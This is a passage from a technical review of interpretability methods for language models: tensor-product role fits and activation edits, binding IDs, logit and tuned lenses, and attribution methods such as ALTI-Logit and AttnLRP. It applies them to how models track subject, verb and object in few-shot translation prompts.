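The score depends on which roles are used. For networks that reverse lists of letters, roles that give a letter's position from both ends scored at least 99.98% in each of ten networks, while roles that count only from the left did poorly. Having more roles doesn't guarantee a higher score. A scheme that describes each letter by its two neighbors did worse than positions from both ends, even though it has 729 roles instead of 21.

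McCoy and colleagues then fitted the formula to seven large language models, using the hidden state at the period after sentences like "The spy helped the poet". They gave the models these subject–verb–object sentences without demonstrations. To find out what that state contained, they trained a separate small transformer, a decoder, to write out the sentence from the state alone. The decoder made no errors on these sentences, even when it received the formula's output instead, with subject, verb and object as the roles.

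The subject is always the second word, though, as in Zhang and McCoy's sentences. A second set included passives, relative clauses and sentences with two clauses. On that set, roles based on a word's position from both ends of the sentence fitted much better than roles based on syntax, even when the decoder had to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The period therefore seems to store mainly word order. That would help explain why Zhang and McCoy's probes succeeded at the period while Denning and colleagues' classifiers mostly failed.

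### Prompts with a worked example

The decoder was a new network trained for the purpose, so its success doesn't show that the language models themselves use this structure. McCoy and colleagues tested whether GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, uses it in six tasks: arithmetic, logic, predicting the output of code, and three that rewrite an English sentence (active to passive, past tense to present, and statement to question).

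All of these prompts contained at least one demonstration. In the passive task, the demonstration was "The swimmer who the politician advised avoided the accountant near the clever gardener", followed by its passive version. Of the six tasks, this one is the most like translation between languages with different word orders, since the model has to move the object to the front and the subject to the end. But every prompt used the same demonstration and also contained the instruction "Passivize the following sentence", so the results can't show what the demonstration contributed.

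DISCOVER replaced the hidden states of the query sentence and the formatting tokens after it at every layer. It left the instruction and the demonstration unchanged. These come first and are identical in every prompt, so their hidden states are always the same.

In the best-fitting role scheme, each token carries itself and every earlier word of the query. Each word's role combines its syntactic position with that of the token carrying it. For instance, the state at "helped" in "The spy helped the poet" would contain "The", "spy" and "helped", with "spy" in the role "subject noun, as carried by the verb". With this scheme, GPT-OSS's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal in all six tasks. Schemes in which each token carried only itself did worse. In the three sentence tasks, roles based on positions counted from both ends did nearly as well as syntactic roles, so the fit alone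 is weak evidence that GPT-OSS tracks syntax.

### Moving an adjective from the object to the subject

Edits to the hidden states provide stronger evidence. Because the formula is a sum, a researcher can subtract one word–role pair and add another. To move "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the basic edit is

$$h' = h - W\big(f_{\text{polite}} \otimes r_{\text{object adjective}}\big) + W\big(f_{\text{polite}} \otimes r_{\text{subject adjective}}\big)$$

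GPT-OSS should then respond as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Activation patching would copy states from a run on that sentence, but here the change comes entirely from the fitted formula.

In the present-tense task, moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98.0% of the time, moving a relative clause 95.8%, and moving a prepositional phrase 89.2%. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit across the six tasks, some changing words and others changing roles. The average accuracy was 90.3%.

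An edit has to change the states at more than one token because attention has already copied information about the word to later positions. To replace "spy" with "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet", McCoy and colleagues edited the states at "spy", "helped", "the", "poet" and the period, in every layer. If they edited only the state at "spy", the other four would still contain information about that word, which GPT-OSS could use when writing its answer. The vectors to subtract and add also differ from token to token, because the role depends on which token's state contains the word.

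They also tried limiting the edit to the target word's own token. Replacing a word still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often. A word's identity therefore seems to be stored mostly at its own token, while information about its role is spread over several. If the same is true in translation, changing the state at a single source noun might change which noun appears in the translation without changing its role.

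The edits could still be moving "polite" to a different numbered position rather than a different syntactic one. McCoy and colleagues checked this with pairs of edits that make the same change in word order but different changes in structure:

| Before | After | Syntactic change |
|---|---|---|
| The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian | The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian | from the phrase modifying the subject to the object |
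| The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian | The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian | from the object to the phrase modifying it |

Both edits move "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth. If only word order mattered, the edit vector for one sentence would work on the other. In the present-tense task, each vector worked every time on its own sentence type and never on the other. The contrast was weaker for relative clauses. In the least clear case, vectors still worked 39% and 61% of the time on the wrong sentence type, compared with 98% and 100% on the right one. So GPT-OSS's states reflect syntactic structure, though probably not only that.

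These edits leave both nouns in their roles, so they don't show that a similar edit could exchange the subject and the object.

### Words in roles the fit has never seen

The simplest alternative to the filler–role account is that the model has a separate feature for each pairing of word and role, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", with nothing in common between them. A good DISCOVER fit can't rule this out, because *W* could act as a lookup table that stores an unrelated vector for every word in every role. This is possible because McCoy and colleagues' simple sentences used only 80 nouns and 16 verbs, and each filler vector had 100 numbers, enough to give every word its own dimension.

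A test on an artificial network that assigned a random vector to each pair of a letter and a position confirmed the problem. DISCOVER fitted this network well on pairs in the training data but failed completely on other pairs. It succeeded on both kinds of pair when tested on a second artificial network, built from real tensor products.

McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some word-role pairs when fitting the formula to language models. "Scientist", for example, might appear in the training sentences as an object but never as a subject. This tests whether the state for "scientist" as subject can be predicted from other words as subjects and from "scientist" in other roles. It doesn't test whether the language model can use familiar words in new ways, because the model has already seen "scientist" in both roles. If pairs had nothing in common, the best strategy would be to assign the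 *n* leftover words to the *n* empty slots at random, which would get them all right with probability 1/*n*! (50% for two words, about 4% for four).

With two withheld pairs, GPT-OSS's accuracy on the validation data was 100% in the three sentence tasks but only 43% in arithmetic. For the period states of the seven language models, accuracy was well above the baseline except in some models' first layer. However, McCoy and colleagues often had to add a penalty that discouraged the fit from using unnecessary dimensions. In tests on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 with five withheld pairs, the fit scored 0% without the penalty and 86% to 90% with it. The penalty can't create regularities that aren't in the hidden states, so these scores show that an ordinary fit can miss regularities that are there.

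The sentences in this test followed fixed templates, so withholding a syntactic role also meant withholding a position. The results show that words combine with slots in a regular way, but not whether those slots are syntactic roles or positions.

McCoy and colleagues, and Zhang and McCoy, also argue that separate features would be too numerous. With 50,000 words and 100 roles, a model would need 5 million vectors to have one for each word-role pair, instead of 50,100 to have one for each word and each role. A model is therefore unlikely to use only separate features, but it could still have them for common pairs in addition to a general system.

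A word-role pair can have its own direction and still share structure with other pairs. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) studied a network trained on the board game Othello, from which linear probes can read the state of the board. They fitted a probe with one set of vectors for squares, another for colors and a matrix that combines them. They could recover the ordinary linear probes from this probe's parameters.

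### Tags that mark which words belong together

A model may not need to pack a whole sentence into one vector. It could leave each word at its own token and add a tag to show which words go together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found such tags, which they call binding IDs, with short passages about where people live. In one, Alice's home is the capital of France and Bob's is the capital of Thailand. Asked where Bob lives, the model has to connect Bob to Thailand. In their account, Alice and France have tag 0 and Bob and Thailand have tag 1:

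$$h_{\text{Bob}} = f(\text{Bob}) + b_{\text{person}}(1) \qquad h_{\text{Thailand}} = f(\text{Thailand}) + b_{\text{country}}(1)$$

They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many passages, then used it to swap the tags of the two countries in LLaMA 30B. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now connected Alice to Thailand and Bob to France. Swapping the tags of the two people had the same effect, and swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

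Addition failed for "cats chase dogs", but it works here because each word keeps its own vector. The pair of states "cats + tag 0" and "dogs + tag 1" differs from the pair "dogs + tag 0" and "cats + tag 1". If the model added each pair into a single vector, the totals would be the same, and the link between each word and its tag would be lost. Additive tags can therefore be enough for words stored at their own tokens, but not for a whole sentence stored at its period.

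Binding IDs also carry different information from grammatical roles. They connect Bob to Thailand instead of France, but the model doesn't need a tag to tell that Bob is the resident and Thailand is the country. In "the woman sees the child", either noun could be doing the seeing, and a tag shared by the whole clause wouldn't show which one is. In a few-shot prompt, shared tags could still keep the nouns of the query apart from those of the demonstrations.

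It is unknown whether models use these tags in translation. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in a three-pair version of the capitals task with tags from other tasks. Accuracy was between 71% and 87% with tags from three of those tasks, but only 47% with tags from a task about short biographies, where guessing on the capitals task gives 33%. They also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

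Later work found that models retrieve linked words in several ways at once. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, separated them with pairs of prompts. One prompt reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. The other reads "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea" and asks what Ann loves. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the second prompt into the first, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer. The new answer depends on what that state contains:

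| Mechanism | What the copied state contains | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the number of the clause (second) | jam |
| Lexical | the word in the question (Ann) | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |

All three mechanisms occurred in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B with 20 clauses, the positional mechanism was the main one for the first and last clauses but accounted for only about 20% of answers for the middle clauses. A formula that combined all three mechanisms matched the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical. A formula that used only the positional mechanism scored 0.44.

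Word order determines which of the other two mechanisms, lexical or pointer, helps. For "Who loves tea?", the answer, "Tim", comes before "tea", so the state at "Tim" can't contain "tea" and a lexical lookup fails. The model then relies on a pointer. For "What does Tim love?", the answer comes after "Tim", so the lexical mechanism works. Because English puts the subject first, finding the object from the subject may work differently from finding the subject from the object. In a short translation prompt, where the query comes last, the positional mechanism may be enough to find the right clause.

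The models may also delay combining this information until it is needed. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models descriptions of seven boxes whose contents changed, without demonstrations, followed by "Box 1 contains the". At that last token in CodeLlama 13B, linear probes identified whether an object was in Box 1 with nearly 90% accuracy, but probes for which box each object was in were less than 30% accurate. The model seems to have collected only the information required to complete the sentence. If translation works similarly, a probe could fail to find all three roles at the end of the query sentence even though the model can still retrieve each one when predicting the next word.

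### Telling the accounts apart

For a single noun at its own token, the three accounts make different predictions about how the hidden state changes with the noun's role:

| Account | State for word *w* in role *r* | Difference between subject and object |
|---|---|---|
| Additive tag | $f_w + b_r$ | the same for every word |
| Filler–role product | $W(f_w \otimes r) + b$ | varies, but predictable from the word's vector |
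| Separate features | $v_{w,r}$ | not predictable from other words |

The product formula includes additive tags as a special case. If every filler vector and every role vector ends in a 1, their product contains a copy of each original vector, and *W* can keep those copies and discard the rest. The product formula can therefore fit well even if the model uses simple tags. To tell the accounts apart, a researcher could fit each formula to the states of many nouns in both roles, leaving out "window" as an object, and then use each formula to predict the missing state. If the additive formula does as well as the product formula, tags are enough. If neither beats chance, separate features become more likely. Substituting the predicted states into a translation prompt would then show whether the difference affects the translation.

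Even if a product formula fit the hidden states well, it would describe only their form. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that networks compute tensor products, and they note that the formula can contain more information than the network does. For example, a formula whose roles give positions from both ends can perfectly fit a network that encodes positions only from the left. Other ways of multiplying fillers by roles are also special cases of the formula, so a good fit doesn't show which of them a network uses.

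The decoder reconstructed 71% of the varied sentences from the real states in GPT-OSS's middle layer, but 96% from the formula's approximations of those states. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real states follow the structure only approximately. The edits show that GPT-OSS's answers depend on that structure, but how its attention heads and feed-forward layers produce it is still unknown.

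## Reading the next word and its causes from inside the model

The logit lens applies a model's output layer to earlier hidden states. Unlike a probe, it needs no labeled examples or training, but it only previews the next word. In a translation prompt, the next word depends on each word's grammatical role. After "kadın", for example, the model should produce the object, "pencereyi", before the verb, "kapatır". A researcher can find the layer at which the object starts to score higher than the verb, then calculate how much each model component or prompt word contributes to the difference.

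### The logit lens

Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the final state at position *i* is the state after layer ℓ plus everything that later layers add:

$$h_i^{(L)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \sum_{m=\ell+1}^{L} \delta_i^{(m)}$$

Here $\delta_i^{(m)}$ is the combined output of the attention heads and the feed-forward layer in layer *m*. To predict the next word, the model rescales the final state to a standard size, a step written "norm" below, and multiplies it by the output matrix *U*. The logit lens does the same with the later layers' contributions set to zero:

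$$P_\ell(w) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_i^{(\ell)})\big)_w$$

A word's logit is its score before the softmax, the dot product of the word's row in *U* with the rescaled state. The logit lens computes these scores from the states at intermediate layers. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced the method in 2020 and found that GPT-2's predictions moved fairly steadily toward the final answer from one layer to the next.

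The logit lens can only detect information that affects the hidden state's dot products with the rows of *U*. Suppose one number in the hidden state records whether "window" is the subject or the object, and every row of *U* has a zero in that place. Changing the number would not change the lens's ranking of words, but an attention head in the next layer could still read it, and a trained probe could detect it.

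### Comparing the object with the verb

To turn the lens into a measurement of roles, a researcher can follow the object and the verb through the layers at "kadın". It helps to use a source language other than English. With the German source "die Frau schließt das Fenster", there are six words to follow:

| Language | Object | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| German (source) | Fenster | schließt |
| English | window | closes |
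| Turkish (target) | pencereyi | kapatır |

Adding up each column gives one number per layer:

$$D_\ell = \log \frac{P_\ell(\text{Fenster}) + P_\ell(\text{window}) + P_\ell(\text{pencereyi})}{P_\ell(\text{schließt}) + P_\ell(\text{closes}) + P_\ell(\text{kapatır})}$$

A positive value means the state favors the object, in whatever language. Comparing the rows shows which language the state is closest to. If the source were English, the first two rows would be identical, and "window" in a middle layer could be copied from the prompt. *Separating Syntax from Language* tracks objects and verbs through translation prompts in a similar way, and finds English words appearing in the target language's order.

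A positive *D* doesn't show that the model has identified "Fenster" as the object, since copying the last word of the German sentence would give the same result. A low probability for the verb or the subject is weak evidence that the state lacks that word, since the model doesn't need to output the verb until one word later and has already translated the subject.

### Split words, synonyms and shared beginnings

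The lens gives probabilities for tokens, not words. If the vocabulary splits "pencereyi" into "pencere" and "yi", the probability of the whole word is a product:

$$P(\text{pencereyi} \mid \text{kadın}) = P(\text{pencere} \mid \text{kadın}) \times P(\text{yi} \mid \text{kadın pencere})$$

The second factor comes from the hidden state at "pencere", so at "kadın" the lens can show a preference for the object noun but not for its case ending.

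Two candidate words can also begin with the same token. "The child closes the door" is "çocuk kapıyı kapatır" in Turkish, and a tokenizer might split both "kapıyı" (the door) and "kapatır" (closes) after "kap". The lens would then give the object and the verb the same probability at "çocuk", whichever word the model was about to write. The simplest solution is to leave such sentences out.

Synonyms raise the opposite problem. If the researcher checks only "closes", a state that favors "shuts" will seem to have no verb. Adding up the probabilities of all acceptable first tokens avoids this, but the verb and the object should have the same number of acceptable tokens, because in early layers the lens often spreads probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. If the object has five acceptable tokens and the verb has two, the object's total will be about 2.5 times the verb's even when the state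 contains no information about either.

### English words in the middle layers

In the best-known use of the lens on translation prompts, *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues gave Llama 2 models four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word to translate, such as "fleur" ("flower"). They did the same with German and Russian. They picked Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English translations. For the other languages, they dropped words that shared a first token with their English version. Only 55% of the French words, 43% of the German ones and 13% of the Russian ones were single tokens, so they also had to allow for different ways of splitting a word.

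In all three sizes of Llama 2, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70. Neither the source word nor its translation was in English, so the model cannot have copied the English word from the prompt.

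Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of Llama 2 represent concepts, and that these lie closer to English words because 89.7% of the model's training text was English. They did not conclude that the model translates into English first. They measured how closely the hidden states line up with the rows of *U*, on a scale where a typical row scores 100%. The states scored about 20% until around layer 70 and about 30% at the end, so most of a middle-layer state consists of something other than a preference for the next word.

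If the training data matters that much, models trained on other mixtures should look different. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, tested this with prompts containing five translated words, adding up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages. These were their results for English to Chinese:

| Model | Training | Languages visible before the final layers |
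|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | mostly English | mainly English |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 7B | Llama 2 adapted to Chinese | mainly Chinese |
| Aya-23 8B | balanced over 23 languages | English most, with several others |

The other languages in Aya-23 included Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. But English was the source in these prompts, so its high probability could come partly from the word being translated. The wider comparison covers 54 translation tasks, so it doesn't depend on that one language pair. The output language significantly affected the probabilities of 12 of the 13 languages, and the input language significantly affected those of 7.

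The appearance of English in the middle layers is therefore specific to Llama 2 and models trained like it. All of these prompts also involved translating single words, which have no subject or object.

### Bias in early layers, and other lenses

Setting the later layers' contributions to zero is crude, because they are not zero on average. If every later layer tends to push down some common token, the lens will overrate that token at every earlier layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured this bias by averaging the lens's probabilities over many texts and comparing them with the averages of the model's real output. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, while the outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family differed by 0.0068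 bits. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top word was often the word the model had just read, so a lens like this would return "kadın" at "kadın".

A bias toward certain tokens can make *D* positive even when the model has no preference. One way to cancel this bias is to run each query twice, the second time with demonstrations that put the verb before the object, as in "çocuk açar kapıyı", and subtract the second *D* from the first. The query, the position and the six candidate words stay the same. If *D* at some layer is 2.0 after the usual demonstrations and 1.6 after the reversed ones, only 0.4 of it comes from the order in the demonstrations.

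Belrose and colleagues' own solution is the tuned lens, which adjusts the state before the output layer reads it:

$$P_\ell^{\text{tuned}}(w) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_i^{(\ell)} + b_\ell)\big)_w$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average contribution of the later layers. The matrix $A_\ell$ corrects for layers that represent the same information in different directions. The researchers trained a separate pair for each layer to match the model's final output probabilities. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better across the models they tested, which had up to 20 billion parameters. The directions in the hidden states that mattered most to the tuned lens also tended to have an unusually large effect on the models' output when the researchers removed them.

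The training target limits what the tuned lens can show. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because a lens that learns to predict the final Chinese word would learn to turn an English-like state into Chinese, hiding the state they wanted to see. The tuned lens is better suited to measuring how early a linear readout can predict that the object will come next. Like a probe, it may make this prediction from information that the model doesn't use until later.

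Two newer lenses are designed to find words that the model has in its hidden state but may not say next. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It multiplies the state by a matrix that describes how small changes at that layer affect the model's later output, averaged over many prompts and positions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the J-lens as finding, for each word, the internal pattern that makes Claude more likely to say that word later. At "kadın", the J-lens might therefore show both "pencere" and "kapat", which would make it worse than the logit lens for finding the next word but better for checking whether the hidden state already contains the verb. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, the J-lens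 still handles only single tokens and gives noisy results in early layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, its readings were most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth.

The other method is iLens (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026). It runs the model's remaining layers on one hidden state while blocking attention to every other position, so the result can depend only on what that state already contains. In most of the 18 language models they tested, iLens placed the target word in the top ten more often than the logit lens or the J-lens did, and usually at earlier layers. For translation, iLens could show when information about "window" reaches "kadın", because the blocked layers can no longer get it from the source sentence. But those layers can still process the information further, so finding "pencere" at layer 12 would not mean that the state there already pointed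 to that word. By default, iLens also weakens the last fifth of the layers, which push the state toward the next word, so a study of the next word would need to turn that setting off.

### Dividing the object's lead among heads and layers

The lens shows when the object pulls ahead, but not which components put it there. Because the residual stream is a sum, the final state at "kadın" splits into the outputs of all the components that wrote to it:

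$$h_i^{(L)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell,k} a_{k}^{(\ell)} + \sum_{\ell} f^{(\ell)}$$

The terms are the token embedding, the output of each attention head and the output of each feed-forward layer, all at position *i*. The norm step divides this sum by a number *s* that measures its size. If the researcher takes *s* from the actual run and treats it as fixed, each logit becomes a sum over the components *c*, and so does the difference between two logits:

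$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{object}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{verb}) = \sum_{c} \frac{(U_{\text{object}} - U_{\text{verb}}) \cdot c}{s}$$

(Any fixed weights in the norm step can go into *U*.) Researchers call this direct logit attribution. Using a difference has the advantage that the softmax divides both words' scores by the same total, which cancels:

$$\frac{P(\text{object})}{P(\text{verb})} = e^{\,\mathrm{logit}(\text{object}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{verb})}$$

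The following numbers are invented. "Object" and "verb" mean the first tokens of "pencereyi" and "kapatır". The last column shows the factor by which each contribution multiplies the odds.

| Component at "kadın" | Contribution | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Head attending to "window" | +1.2 | 3.32 |
| Head attending to the objects in the demonstrations | +0.5 | 1.65 |
| A late feed-forward layer | −0.3 | 0.74 |
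| Everything else | +0.1 | 1.11 |
| Total | +1.5 | 4.48 |

The object is about 4.5 times as likely as the verb. That could mean probabilities of 45% and 10%, or of 0.9% and 0.2% if the model is about to produce some other word. A researcher should also check the two probabilities themselves.

Without the first head, the sum would be +0.3 and the odds would be 1.35 to 1. The real model might behave differently, because removing the head would also change the input to later layers, which could make up for the loss or make it worse.

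Direct logit attribution also misses everything that happens at other positions. Suppose a head in layer 10 identifies "window" as the object and writes this into the state at "window". A head in layer 20, attending from "kadın", then uses this information to find "window". The method attributes the effect entirely to the second head, although the first identified the role.

### Tracing the prediction back to words in the prompt

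An attention head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to, so its contribution can be divided further. The part that comes from position *j* is

$$\frac{\alpha_{ij}\,(U_{\text{object}} - U_{\text{verb}}) \cdot W_k h_j}{s}$$

By the middle layers, the state at "window" also contains information from "woman" and "closes", so attributing the prediction to "window" alone would be misleading.

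*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called ALTI-Logit. It estimates, layer by layer, how much of each state comes from each input word, then divides that state's contribution to the predicted word's logit among the input words in the same proportions. In the paper's example, two states add 10 and 4 to the logit of the word "time". The input word "upon" makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second, so it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

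The main example is a sentence that begins "A report about the Impressionists", followed by "has" or "have". GPT-2 Small gave "has" a logit 3.1 higher than "have", or odds of about 22 to 1. ALTI-Logit traced this difference to "report", the head noun of the subject, rather than to the plural "Impressionists", which is closer to the verb. Methods based on gradients or on deleting words didn't identify "report" and gave conflicting results.

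Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, reaches the input by a different route. It starts with the logit difference at the output and passes it back one layer at a time, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of unit *i*, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from *i* to *j*, and *R* is the relevance. If a unit with relevance 2 has the value 4, made up of inputs of +5 and −1, the inputs receive relevance of +2.5 and −0.5. Each token's score is the sum of the relevance of the numbers in its embedding. ALTI-Logit, by contrast, leaves each feed-forward layer's contribution at that layer and traces only what passes through attention.

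Both ALTI-Logit and standard LRP treat the attention weights as fixed, so they credit only the words that a head copied from, not the words that caused it to attend there. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, gives half of the relevance to the attention weights and passes it on to the queries and keys that produced them. In few-shot translation, if the demonstrations cause a head at "kadın" to attend to "window" instead of "closes", a method with fixed attention could give "window" all the credit, whereas AttnLRP can give some of it to the demonstrations.

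Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, compared these methods on about 29,000 natural English sentences. Each method had to explain why the model preferred the correct form of a verb to the form with the opposite number. The score is 1 if the verb's subject is the most relevant token, ½ if it is second, and so on, averaged over the sentences:

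| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit was the best method for GPT-2, and AttnLRP was the best for Llama 3. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain the reversal, since the two families have mostly similar components. They also found an error in an earlier benchmark by Ferrando and colleagues, which counted the first subject in the sentence as the right answer even when it belonged to another verb. Correcting this error raised ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 Small from about 0.60 to 0.81.

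These scores measure how well an attribution method agrees with grammar, which can differ from how accurately it describes the model. A model might predict "has" because of another singular word in the sentence, and a perfect attribution method would then score lower for identifying that word. Arras and colleagues used only sentences that the models got right, which makes such cases less likely but doesn't rule them out.

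### Attribution in prompts with demonstrations

The attribution results so far all come from single English sentences. Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, applied attribution to few-shot translation. Their prompts had five demonstrations and covered English-German and English-Russian in both directions. They studied Llama 2 7B and Tower, a version of it trained further for translation. They used ALTI, the part of ALTI-Logit that estimates how words mix across layers, and added up the contributions from each part of the prompt.

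The source side of each demonstration contributed more than its translation. Text length is unlikely to explain this, because the result held in both translation directions, and if the German text were longer, it would be the source in one direction and the translation in the other. Earlier demonstrations also contributed more than later ones. In the models not trained on translated text, the first demonstration contributed the most in over 95% of cases, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

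Zaranis and colleagues tested whether this was purely an effect of position. When they put a description of the task before the demonstrations, it contributed very little. They also replaced the last demonstration with the query sentence and its correct translation, so the model only needed to copy it. This greatly reduced the advantage of the earlier demonstrations, but in the models without translation training, the first demonstration still contributed the most far more often than chance. They suggest that the model also uses this demonstration to identify which languages and format to use.

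The contributions could reveal some of Tower's failures. Tower once copied the translation from the first demonstration word for word, and the query sentence contributed only about a quarter as much as that demonstration's source sentence. Using a low query contribution to detect translations unrelated to their source scored 97.3 for Tower from German to English, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, but 52.3 for Llama 2 from English to Russian.

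The study doesn't show whether the demonstrations helped the model keep track of subject, verb and object. ALTI measures how much each part of the prompt contributes to the final state, whatever the next word is. A demonstration could contribute a great deal by showing that the output should be German, without affecting the choice between object and verb. Testing its effect on that choice would take a contrastive method such as ALTI-Logit or AttnLRP, applied at the one position where the model chooses between them.

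*Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies such an analysis layer by layer to a related task. After two demonstrations, models were given an English passage and a question about it in another language, and had to copy the answer from the passage. Using AttnLRP, the researchers found the layer by which each part of the prompt had accumulated 95% of its relevance. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the question reached that point at roughly 40% of the model's depth and the passage at roughly 70%. They concluded that the model first interprets the question and then looks for the answer. The same measurement at "kadın" might show that the demonstrations, "woman", "closes" and "window" also matter at different depths.

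### Finding heads with gradients

Relevance for words doesn't directly identify the heads responsible. A large model has too many heads to change one by one for every pair of words they might connect. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, use gradients to narrow the search. Their task is translation with preceding sentences as context. To translate "it" into German, for instance, a model has to choose between "er", "sie" and "es" according to the gender of a noun in an earlier sentence. They compute a loss from the probabilities of the correct word and the best wrong one:

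$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; \mu - P(\text{correct}) + \max P(\text{wrong})\big)$$

The loss is zero once the correct word leads by at least the margin μ. Its gradient with respect to an attention weight estimates whether the model would do better if the head attended more from one given word to another. For the highest-ranked heads, this estimate is then checked by setting that attention to 99% and measuring how often the correct word leads. Selecting heads this way reduced computation by more than 96%.

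The ranking is useful but far from perfect. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored between 0.45 and 0.68 at finding the heads that improved accuracy, depending on the model and data. How much a head normally attended to a word did not reliably predict the head's effect on accuracy either. In the running example, the same method could be applied with "pencere" as the correct word and "kapat" as the wrong one, to find heads at "kadın" that should attend to "window". Maka and colleagues haven't tested that contrast.

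### Choosing the contrast

Maka and colleagues also tried a loss that depended only on the correct word's probability. On the ContraPro pronoun test, with the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM and five sentences of context, it scored 0.005, compared with 0.536 for the contrastive loss. Most of the factors that make a German pronoun likely at a given point in a sentence are unrelated to its gender. Subtracting another pronoun's score removes the factors the two share.

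In the translation prompt, the choice of contrast therefore determines what an attribution measures:

| Position | Preferred token | Contrast | What the difference reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| after "kadın" | pencere | kapat | object or verb next |
| after "kadın" | pencere | window | Turkish or English |
| after "kadın", for "the woman sees the child" | çocu | kadın | which noun is still to come |
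| after "kadın pencere" | yi | de (locative) | object or location |

The tokens are examples, and a real vocabulary may split the words at different points. Only the first and last rows directly concern grammatical structure, and even there the two tokens differ in other ways. "Pencere" is a noun and "kapat" is a verb, and one may be more common than the other.

When a model makes a mistake, the obvious contrast is the token it should have produced. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used AttnLRP to study failures on ordinary benchmarks, accepted an alternative token only if putting it in place of the wrong one led to a correct answer. It also required the two tokens' logits to differ by more than 1, or odds of about 2.7 to 1, so that rounding errors couldn't account for the difference. Depending on the benchmark, only 17% to 41% of failures had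 a pair of tokens that met these criteria. For a translation that wrongly continues with "kapatır", the substitution test would mean forcing the model to write "pencere" instead and checking that it goes on to produce "pencereyi kapatır".

In one of their cases, a prompt told Qwen3 0.6B not to use commas, but the model produced one where it could have written "and". Contrasting the two options showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had no relevance against the comma, whereas in the larger Qwen3 4B it did. A translation prompt could fail in the same way if its demonstrations put the object before the verb but their word order had no influence on which of the two the model wrote next.

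### Relevance on the first token

Attribution methods often give a large share of relevance to the marker that begins the text, which has no meaning of its own. Arras and colleagues saw this with ALTI-Logit on Llama 3.2 1B, where the marker received a high score alongside the subject. This is probably because attention weights have to add up to one, so heads with nothing useful to attend to often put most of their attention on the first token, a pattern researchers call an attention sink.

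The effect can distort a comparison of the other words. If the marker has a relevance of 3.0, "window" 0.6 and "closes" 0.3, then "window" accounts for only 15% of the total, but two thirds of the relevance assigned to the words. Tan and colleagues therefore left out these special tokens when they scaled their scores. Reporting the marker's score as well is safer, since a large one could mean that much of the preference doesn't depend on any particular word.

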